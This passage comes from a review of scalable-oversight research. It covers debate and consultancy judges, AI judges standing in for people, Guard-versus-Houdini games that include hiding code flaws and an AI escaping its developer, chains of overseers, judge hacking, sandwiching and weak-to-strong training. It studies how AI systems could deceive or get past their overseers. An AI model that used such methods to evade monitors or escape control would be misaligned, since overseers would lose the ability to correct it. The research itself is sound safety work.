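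Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. In each pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether a better critic would help a judge that doesn't verify, or whether verification would help when the critic is no better than the judge. Both puzzle pairs succeeded, and the judges found the puzzles much harder than the programming problems, so the type of task may explain part of the difference. Because the critics were free to give their honest opinion, the results are little evidence about critics that try to mislead the judge.

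### People and AI models after a debate

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judges across five experiments. Among the 92 who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, with 19 switching from the wrong answer to the right one and four switching the other way. In the consultancy experiment, 80 people each heard from a single adviser. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 away from it, but average confidence across the group rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Debate seems to have helped people resist bad arguments, whereas consultancy mostly made them more certain.

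Carro and colleagues tested eight weaker AI models without giving them any beliefs in advance, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Before the debate, the eight AI models answered about 80% of the questions correctly, probably because the facts were in their training data, while the people scored below 50%. The models therefore had less to gain. Carro and colleagues also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have domain experts check them. One statement they counted as false is that the United States funded research into supersonic airliners in the 1970s and then gave up. That is close to what happened. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in 1971, so a knowledgeable judge might reasonably have chosen that statement.

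Carro and colleagues relied on the human judges' lack of expertise and the AI judges' lower benchmark rankings to establish a capability gap. They also checked for the gap by having every judge answer the question once before the debate. They prefer benchmarks to withholding a text from the judge because benchmarks cover many abilities at once, and a future system will probably be ahead on many of them.

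They call the measure limited because the gap between the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and the leading commercial judges is small, and because they did not vary the gap while keeping everything else the same. They also did not report how well Opus 4.5 answers the questions itself, arguing that a debater defending the false statement needs persuasiveness more than knowledge. This is a fair point, but it means that the benchmarks may measure the wrong gap. There is no number for people, only the assumption that they are further behind Opus 4.5 than the AI judges are.

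### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

Judges who can't follow a debate may do better if the debaters stop trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a method in which two AI advisers try to find the truth together. They look for the *crux*, the specific claim or step on which their disagreement depends. In each of up to five rounds, each adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

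The test used expert-level multiple-choice questions on which the two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. The weak judges averaged 19.6% without help, 49.2% after an ordinary debate and 62.1% after collaborative resolution. The reason is easy to see from a simplified version of the formula that Jiang and colleagues give:

$$\text{judge's accuracy} \approx P(\text{advisers agree on the right answer}) + q \cdot P(\text{advisers still disagree})$$

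Here $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers disagree. Debaters can't change sides, so the judge's accuracy after a debate is $q$, which is 50% for a judge that can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Collaboration gives such a judge higher accuracy if the advisers converge on the truth more than half the time.

Jiang and colleagues also compared judges of different strengths, using GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers. Collaborative resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Stronger judges can apparently benefit from seeing two advisers attack each other's arguments.

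The method works for weak judges because it leaves them little to do. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. The judge's verdicts improved, but there is no sign that it got better at checking answers. Always trusting the adviser that was more accurate on these questions would have scored about 65%, slightly more than the 62.1% from the discussion.

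Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably, and note that a dishonest adviser would undermine debate as well. But a judge that accepts nearly every answer the advisers agree on offers no protection if both make the same mistake or try to deceive it. Collaborative resolution is therefore a reasonable way to get better answers from advisers the overseer already has grounds to trust, but a poor test of whether they are trustworthy.

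### Whether a weak AI model can stand in for a person

All the judges in the last experiment were AI models. Researchers often use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected more than 75,000 judgments from AI models and 507 from people. AI judges are useful for scalable oversight only if they respond to debate as people equally far behind the debater would.

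Rahman and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the COVID-19 claims correctly, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o and 70.7% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. By this measure, all three judges are about equally far behind any given debater. Debate also worked better than consultancy for every type of judge, so an experimenter with only AI judges would have correctly chosen debate.

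However, the AI judges agreed with people on only about 68% of the claims. Two judges that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions even if their errors were independent. At 68% agreement, the AI judge was right on about half of the claims that people got wrong, and vice versa. An experimenter who used the AI judge to find arguments that fool people would miss many of them and report others that do not fool people.

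People and Qwen2.5-7B also no longer scored equally when consultancy replaced debate, with people at 60.0% and the model at 51.7%. The advantage of debate over consultancy was therefore 10 points for people and 19 for the model. Giving GPT-4o the background and beliefs of the human participants didn't make it a better substitute for them in debate. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, well above theirs, while its agreement with them stayed at about 66%.

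Carro and colleagues came closer to matching the starting points of AI and human judges by instructing the AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Three of these AI judges started between 50% and 54%, nearer to the human judges' 41.3%. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 1.5 points, GPT-4o gained 7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, while the human judges gained 16.

The judges also differed in how firmly they held their beliefs, which the averages don't show. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one, while people were right 62% and 20% of the time. After the debate, people with false beliefs rose to 44%, but the group was too small for the increase to be statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs fell to 8%. It may have been following the instruction to hold the belief, which people don't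 have to do.

Choosing a model of roughly the right strength doesn't guarantee humanlike judgment either. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) had AI models and people rate debate speeches, and some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. But the small models Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B did better than the more capable GPT-4o. The problem also appears outside debate. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduce the direction of human results while others distort their size.

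The evidence therefore doesn't show that an AI model can replace a person just because the measured gap is the same. AI judges are still useful for cheaply trying out many versions of a method before people test the most promising ones. A developer who wants to rely on them for more than that could give people and the AI judge the same few hundred transcripts, half of them with a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The developer should then compare which wrong answers the people and the AI judge accept and which arguments change their answers, and repeat the comparison whenever the debaters or the method change.

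## How oversight success changes as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight worsens as the overseen system becomes more capable relative to its overseer. Experiments with a handful of judges and debaters can't show this. They treated oversight as a game between the Guard, who is the overseer, and Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Every game has a winner, so the Guard's share of wins is the probability that oversight succeeds.

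### From general ability to skill at one game

Engels and colleagues had 15 language models, all from early 2025 or before, play one another as both overseer and opponent. They then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates. Each model gets two ratings per game, one for each role, because a model that is good at spotting lies may be bad at telling them.

For general ability, they took ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The *general gap* is the opponent's Arena rating minus the overseer's. The *domain gap* is the opponent's rating in the game minus the overseer's, each in its own role. Only the domain gap predicts who wins, so the framework needs a way to get from general ability to skill at a game. Engels and colleagues propose a curve with three parts:

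$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a model's general rating and $E$ is its rating in the game. Below $g_1$, the model is too weak to play properly. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, its game rating rises by $\alpha$ points for every point of general rating. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as anyone can.

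A counting game shows all three parts. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21, because however many numbers the opponent says, the first player can reply with enough to make five across the two turns.

Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. Among the weakest models, whose programs often broke the rules, ratings did not rise with general ability. Ratings then rose roughly in a straight line until the models reliably found the winning strategy, after which extra general ability made no difference. Models that had reached this point had higher ratings when they went first than when they went second, because the rules favour the first player. Oversight could work the same way, with the rules deciding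 the result once both sides play perfectly.

### Results in four oversight games

In the debate game, a judge reads three rounds of argument and wins by picking the right answer. In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify the one player secretly eliminating them. The other two games involve hiding a flaw in a program and playing out a story in which an AI tries to escape from the company that built it.

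| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages come from the abstract of the paper Engels and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Another version of the paper gives 51.4% for debate and 9.8% for the escape story, so the decimals mean little. Each figure assumes the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, which the next part explains.

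Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but its best strategy beats a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time, by only 1.7 points. The equivalent of a coin toss in Mafia is to remove a random player each day, which would win the villagers 38% of games that open with a day and 47% of games that open with a night. If the 13.5% estimate is right, villagers facing such a strong opponent would win more often by removing players at random than by discussing whom to remove.

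The slopes show how oversight changes with ability, but not how well it works to begin with. Debate and the escape story both have a rising line for overseers and a nearly flat one for opponents, yet their success rates are more than 40 points apart because opponents in the escape story start with a large lead. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for oversight methods in which the overseer is ahead at equal general ability and gains more than the opponent from each increase in ability.

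Engels and colleagues take the flat line in debate as a promising sign that a good judge may stay effective against very persuasive debaters. But the line may be flat because the opponent supplies both debaters, so a more capable opponent argues better for both the truth and the falsehood, and the two improvements cancel out. In that case, the result would be little evidence of how well a judge would handle a system that argues unopposed, or two debaters that cooperate to fool the judge, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge as a possibility.

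In the code game, more capable models were more likely to produce a valid program, meaning one that met the game's rules and contained a working flaw, but they were no better at hiding the flaw. The steep line therefore reflects programming skill much more than deception. It could flatten once models nearly always produce a valid program.

### Chains of overseers

*Nested scalable oversight* divides a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on up to the target system. Every step has to succeed. If all the steps are equally large and both lines have a slope of 1, the probability that a chain of $n$ steps succeeds is

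$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{\,(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $G$ is the general gap between the first overseer and the target system, and $D$ is the domain gap between them.

If the general gap is 400 and the domain gap is 0, the target system is far ahead of the first overseer in general ability but only level with it at this game. This implies that the game gives overseers a big advantage, because at equal general ability the overseer would be 400 points ahead and win 91% of the time.

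| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Oversight is most likely to succeed when the gap is split into two steps. This raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 76%, which more than makes up for having to succeed twice. Further splits raise that chance by less and less, because it can't exceed 91%, and every extra step is another chance to fail.

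Chains don't help if the game is even, meaning that an overseer and an opponent of equal general ability each win half the time. When the general gap and the domain gap are both 400, for example, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time and two steps succeed 5.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that, with slopes of 1, a single step is always best when the two gaps are equal. When the overseer's advantage is very large, the best number of steps is about one for every 174 points of general gap.

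One result is that a larger general gap makes oversight easier, but only if the domain gap stays fixed. With a domain gap of 0, increasing the general gap from 400 to 800 raises the best chain's success rate from 57.7% to 88%. But a system that is 800 points ahead in general ability and only level with its overseer at the game must be unusually bad at the game for its ability, and so must the intermediate systems. In the four games, where ability and skill follow the fitted lines, success generally falls as the general gap grows.

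A company would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each round has a probability $p$ of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control after $k$ rounds is $(1-p)^k$. With a 1% risk per round, that chance falls to about half after 69 rounds. With the 42% risk of the best chain in the table, it falls below half after two rounds.

### Whether the steps are independent

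Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they note that errors could build up or shrink along a real chain.

In the two-step case, the second overseer has a 76% chance of success only if it is as good and trustworthy as assumed. The first overseer could win its game and still approve a model with a subtle fault that makes it a worse overseer. If that fault lowers the chance of success at the second step below 66%, the whole chain does worse than a single step. Winning one game is also weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a different job. For example, catching a flaw in one program doesn't show that the model that wrote it will review other programs honestly.

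Dependence between the steps can also raise the chain's success rate. If both steps succeed or fail on exactly the same cases, perhaps because some cases are easy for every overseer, the chain succeeds 76% of the time instead of 57.7%. Nobody knows which kind of dependence a real chain would have. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar problem about AI systems that do safety research. Their results may share sources of uncertainty, which makes it hard to combine separate judgements into one verdict on the next system.

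### Ratings from people's votes

Engels and colleagues use the Arena rating as a stand-in for general intelligence, but it measures which answers people prefer. They suspect this is why a few models did not fit the curve in the counting game. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites Wu and Aji's finding that a single Elo rating overweights fluent style and underweights factual accuracy. *Who Defines "Best"* (2026) adds that preference votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward honesty, a drawback in a measure used to study deception.

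Developers can also raise their ratings without improving their models much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Some companies could test several versions this way and publish only the best result. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but they analysed two million votes and tested the effect of multiple submissions themselves.

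Training on Arena data may distort the ratings more. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test of Arena-style prompts. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 200 points against the same opposition. The models that Engels and colleagues list span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377.

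Random errors in the general ratings tend to make the fitted lines too flat for both overseers and opponents. Correcting for these errors could raise or lower the success estimate at 400 points, depending on which line became steeper.

### Opponents that play a part

The opponents in the four games deceive because they are prompted to. Engels and colleagues could not train them to deceive, since many of the models belong to companies that don't allow such training, and they warn that prompting may understate what a truly hostile model could do. A model that has practised against an overseer thousands of times might find weaknesses that a model that was only prompted to deceive would miss.

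In the escape story, a third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events and decides whether the AI has escaped. A win therefore shows that a plan convinced the narrator, and convincing the narrator is much easier than carrying out the plan. Engels and colleagues also changed the rules several times to make escape harder, so their estimate of 9.4% depends on where they stopped. They say it is too early to conclude anything from the high escape rates.

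They left Claude 3.5 Haiku out of this game because it consistently refused to play. Its Arena rating of 1236 is close to the average of the models they list, so leaving it out probably had little effect on the slopes of the lines. Omitting it also meant they didn't have to decide whether a refusal counts as a loss, but the results describe only models that don't refuse to play.

### Beyond the tested range

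The models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points, so all four estimates for a general gap of 400 points depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. In the code game, even the strongest opponents did not get past the weakest overseers much more than half the time. The 10.0% success rate for overseers in that game comes from extending a steep line, and no pairing in the experiment produced a rate that low.

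The 400-point estimates call for caution because Engels and colleagues assume that the straight lines continue, while the three-part curve implies that they eventually end. In an even game where both slopes are 1, the overseer wins 9% of the time at a gap of 400. If the opponent's skill plateaus 274 points above the overseer, the overseer wins 17% of the time instead. If the overseers level off first, a chain of them will do worse than predicted.

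Debate also shows a limit of the Elo formula, which allows the success rate to fall to zero. In their original summary of the work, Engels and colleagues wrote that success in their games falls to about zero beyond a gap of roughly 1,000 points. That can't be true of debate, because a judge who tossed a coin would still be right about half the time.

The gap may change in kind as well as size. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an experiment in which a weaker model judges a stronger one, and warns that the two models have similar designs and training data. People overseeing a superhuman system might fail in ways that a small language model judging a larger one does not.

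### The gap and the overseer's own ability

Even with perfect straight lines, a gap of 400 points does not determine the success rate. If the overseer has a general rating of $x$ and the opponent is $G$ points ahead, the domain gap is

$$D = c + (m_H - m_G)\,x + m_H\,G$$

where $m_G$ and $m_H$ are the slopes for overseers and opponents, and $c$ is a constant for the game. The overseer's own rating $x$ drops out only when the slopes are equal. Suppose the opponent's slope is 2 and the overseer's is 1, and the overseer currently wins half its games. If both sides improve by 100 general points, the general gap stays the same but the overseer's success falls to 36%. With slopes of 0 and 1, as in a simplified version of debate, it would rise to 64%.

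Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, tested directly whether the gap or the judge's own ability matters more. Small models were trained on school mathematics with a fixed AI judge deciding which answers to reward, and they gradually learned to get wrong answers accepted. In both of the comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over the model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap set the pace. How badly the model eventually fooled a judge depended more on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start than on the size of its lead.

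This is suggestive, but Wang had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, whereas scalable oversight is about overseers that are less capable than the systems they oversee.

Some of the harm from a growing gap may be fixable by resetting the overseer's pass mark. *Sample, Mix, or Verify* (2026) examined 19 reward models, which are programs that score answers. With a fixed pass mark, wrong answers from stronger models passed more often. The difference disappeared once the researchers reset the pass mark for each model so that right answers passed equally often. Stronger models' answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong. An overseer that keeps an old pass mark for a newer, stronger system may therefore seem further behind than it is. Resetting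 the pass mark requires a graded score, so it can't be done for a test that gives only a pass or a fail.

### The reward for honesty

A success rate shows whether the overseer wins, but developers who use oversight in training also need to know whether honesty pays. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their benchmark for this purpose. They compare the agent score difference, their measure of the reward for honesty, with the *expected agent score*, which is meant to capture the AI's capability:

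$$\text{EAS} = q_{\text{true}}\,S_{\text{true}} + q_{\text{false}}\,S_{\text{false}}$$

$S_{\text{true}}$ and $S_{\text{false}}$ are the AI's scores for arguing each side, and the two values of $q$ are the probabilities that it chooses each side. In the main results, the AI is more likely to choose the side that gives it the higher score. The method should keep working as systems improve if the reward for honesty rises with the expected agent score, but if that reward falls as the score rises, more capable systems will have a stronger incentive to lie.

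The trial used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. Three models argued. Two of them argued both with and without a calculator, making five systems in total. The reward for honesty is at most 2 on the squared-error scale, and 0 means honesty brings no advantage.

| Method | Reward for honesty | Change in that reward per point of expected agent score |
|---|---|---|
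| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | +0.7 to +2.0 |
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | – |
| Judge hears one argument, with no questions | 1.23 | +12.1 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −7.2 to +6.8 |

Debate came first by a small margin. Under the scoring formula, its results correspond to an average confidence of 84% to 86% in the right answer, compared with 81% when the judge answered alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument that the judge could not question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate.

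The positive slopes for debate are partly a result of how the two measures are calculated, so they don't necessarily show that more capable debaters increase the reward for honesty. When two copies of the same model debate simultaneously, the reward for honesty and the expected agent score both depend only on the judge's confidence in the truth. If that confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9 on a question, the reward rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the agent score from −0.36 to −0.29. Both would rise even if only the judge had improved. The Arena ratings have faults, but they avoid this problem because they measure capability with a separate test.

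The slopes are also very uncertain because there are only five arguing systems, as the range for consultancy shows. The benchmark has the same weakness as the role-played games, because the models lie only when a prompt assigns them the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should examine the worst cases as well as the average, because a system that is honest on 99 questions could still do great damage if it gains from lying on the hundredth.

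## Measuring a system more capable than its testers

In nearly all of these oversight experiments, the researchers knew which answers were right. Animal researchers usually do too, since an experimenter who hides a grape under a cup knows which cup it is. But people who test a system more capable than any expert may be unable to write hard enough tasks, mark the answers, or recognise an ability that people don't have.

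Only the last of these has much of a history in animal research. Lazzaro Spallanzani found in the 1790s that blinded bats still avoided obstacles. Nobody could explain it until Donald Griffin and Robert Galambos showed around 1940 that bats use the echoes of calls too high for people to hear. But Spallanzani could see that the bats weren't hitting anything. If an AI system can identify who wrote a few lines of text, nobody will find out until somebody thinks to test for that ability.

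### Whether a weaker tester can find only a lower bound

These problems suggest that a weaker tester can establish only a lower bound on the capability gap, meaning a figure that the true gap can't be below but may be far above. The argument has four premises:

1. To measure a system's ability, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails.
2. Testers can write and mark only tasks that they could solve themselves, given enough time and help.
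3. A system more capable than the testers solves all of those tasks.
4. At a perfect score, a slightly better system and a vastly better one look the same.

The third premise is too strong, because a system that is more capable than its testers overall may still fail at things they find easy. The second premise is also false for at least three kinds of test.

In a head-to-head contest such as chess, the rules determine who wins, so people can rate programs that no human can beat by having them play one another, without understanding their moves. A direct match against a much weaker player gives only a lower bound on the gap. If the system wins all 100 games against its overseer, the overseer's chance of winning a game is probably below 3%, which puts the gap at 600 Elo points or more, with no upper limit. Matches with players of intermediate strength can be used to estimate the full gap if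 the Elo formula holds along the whole chain. But most of an overseer's work has no rules that determine a winner, and if people vote for the better answer instead, the result again depends on the weaker party's judgement.

Some problems have answers that a computer can check. A tester can create some of these by starting from the answer, as when making a Sudoku puzzle from a finished grid. For example, the tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a system to recover them from the product, which may be more than anyone can do. Testers can also use open problems, where nobody knows the answer in advance, because programs can check formal proofs line by line. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem among those that AI agents have solved.

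The share of open problems solved can show which of two AI systems is more capable, even if both far exceed the tester. It is less useful for measuring the gap between these systems and people, because people score zero on open problems by definition. Failures are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is.

For a third kind of task, the answer arrives later. Testers can ask for a forecast of next month's inflation or the result of a future experiment. People can make the same forecasts, so people and the system may both score well away from the floor and the ceiling, and the difference between their scores then estimates the gap instead of only bounding it. But testers need many forecasts, since 100 yes-or-no questions fix a score of 70% only to within about nine points either way. Chance also limits how well anyone can do. If the best possible forecaster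 would be right 75% of the time, a system at 74% is near the limit but only four points ahead of a person at 70%.

The argument for a lower bound therefore doesn't hold in general. It still applies to work that no referee, mechanical check or outcome can settle, such as judging whether a research plan is sound. It also depends on the testers' marks being correct.

### When the answer key is wrong

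Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors changed some of the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers. They could then reuse their own work, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and adapt it. This is another way for testers to write tasks that are harder for the system than for themselves.

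With internet access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the contributors' own solutions. Astra's answer was right in each case.

To see how this affects a gap, suppose the key was wrong for four problems, all of which both systems had solved.

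| Answer key | Astra | Opus 5.5 | Gap in percentage points | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With four errors | 90% | 84% | 6 | 94 |
| Corrected | 98% | 92% | 6 | 252 |

The gap in percentage points doesn't change, but the Elo gap more than doubles. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so some of the difference between the two systems may be luck. The experts who wrote the faulty key score 100% under it by definition, ten points ahead of Astra, but 92% under the corrected key, six points behind.

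The corrections could also have favoured Astra. People tend to recheck answers that disagree with the key, so a mistake shared by the system and the key can go unnoticed. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely, though the answers are numbers that are hard to hit by accident. Testers can reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the answers that match the key. In disputed cases, they can show experts both answers without revealing which one came from the key.

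Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that gave a curve and asked for the differential equation behind it. No agent solved it. The contributor had started from the equation, much as a tester starts from two primes. But Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit in Astra's physics ability.

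Faulty marking is common in older benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six of them. On four, the physicists examined 250 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed every attempt. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. Only 12 were real errors by the model. The corrections changed the gap between models in different ways:

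| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol, before and after | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before and after | GPT's lead before | GPT's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5%, 90.2% | 46.5%, 89.9% | −20.0 | +0.3 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3%, 78.7% | 41.0%, 64.9% | +6.3 | +13.8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0%, 87.2% | 50.5%, 78.1% | +10.5 | +9.2 |
| CritPt | 32.3%, 87.5% | 17.7%, 54.6% | +14.6 | +32.9 |

On PHYBench, a 20-point lead for Gemini disappeared. The benchmark's grader compared the form of mathematical expressions, so it gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ when the answer key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. Much of Gemini's lead therefore probably came from differences in notation. The other three rows are harder to interpret because GPT-5.6-Sol had tools and Gemini did not. The corrected scores also exclude questions the physicists could not repair or, on some benchmarks, every question they found defective.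 For CritPt, the auditors had no access to the official answers and worked out their own.

A much weaker overseer could have caught some of the real errors. On one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals.

Errors in an answer key matter most when a system's true score is close to 100%. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong and the system never gives the same wrong answer. If the system correctly solves 60% of the problems, the key causes about 7% of its apparent errors. If it solves 99%, the key causes 83% of them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 42% to 48% of the five best models' errors on a collection of difficult photographs were on images that its checks flagged as mislabelled. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on tax rules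 whose answers came from a program. The program had left out an instruction that an amount can't fall below zero. Restoring it changed 27 of the 300 answers, so a perfect system would have scored 91% against the original key.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can also study weak oversight indirectly, in experiments where the overseer doesn't know the answers but somebody else does. Ajeya Cotra proposed one such design in 2021, now called *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For example, a model may know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without help from the doctors, who check the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people with little programming knowledge who direct an AI system that develops software. It measures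 success by how close their supervision comes to that of experts.

In an early sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said.

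This rule can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without any skill at checking. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get $0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.70 = 79\%$. But if the model's correct answers already include everything the person knows, the rule gives 70%, the same as the model alone. The benefit disappears as models learn what people know, which is just when oversight becomes difficult.

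Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, whose original answers were right on exactly three of them. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. The figures imply that people ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, and rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. In 20 of those 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the total overstates people's skill.

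Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Offering a bonus made no clear difference either. GPT-3.5 is very old by now, but with a newer model, it would be harder to do better than simply accepting the model's answer. Newer models also leave fewer tasks suitable for sandwiching, which needs experts who know more than the model.

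### Weak-to-strong training

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small AI model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do.

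If the student only copied its teacher, it would score the same. Burns and colleagues found that students nearly always did better, and measured by how much with the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. If poor elicitation in the third step lowers the measured ceiling to 77%, the PGR rises to $15/17 = 0.88$, although the student is no better. An underestimated ceiling therefore makes the oversight look more successful than it was. For a system that has surpassed all experts, there may be no correct answers to train on or mark with, and then nobody could calculate the PGR.

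In the experiments, students trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap to GPT-4 on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, though this is the task closest to how developers train AI systems on human feedback.

A high PGR doesn't mean that the gap was small or that little of it remains. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used two teachers of different sizes, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B, with the same student, Qwen-14B.

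| Teacher and task | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap in points | PGR | Points not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 28.7 | 0.46 | 15.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B, science questions | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 9.6 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2, yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 25.0 | 0.04 | 24.0 |

On the science questions, both teachers have almost the same PGR, but GPT-2's gap is three times as large as Qwen-1.8B's. On the reading questions, GPT-2's gap is about as large as on the science questions, but its student recovered almost none of it.

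A student can outperform its teacher even when the two have the same capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove this for linear regression with a student and teacher of identical design in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. If the student sees a moderate number of the teacher's labels, it can pick up more of the teacher's knowledge than of its random errors. If it sees too many, it copies the errors as well.

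Researchers also explain the student's extra ability in different ways. Burns and colleagues think the labels bring out what the student already knows, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of this kind. But Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a teacher can also add knowledge the student lacks, so a student that scores 60% might learn from a teacher that scores 70% and reach 75%. Any part of the gain that comes from the teacher's knowledge doesn't measure the student's hidden ability.

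### From stand-ins to people and stronger systems

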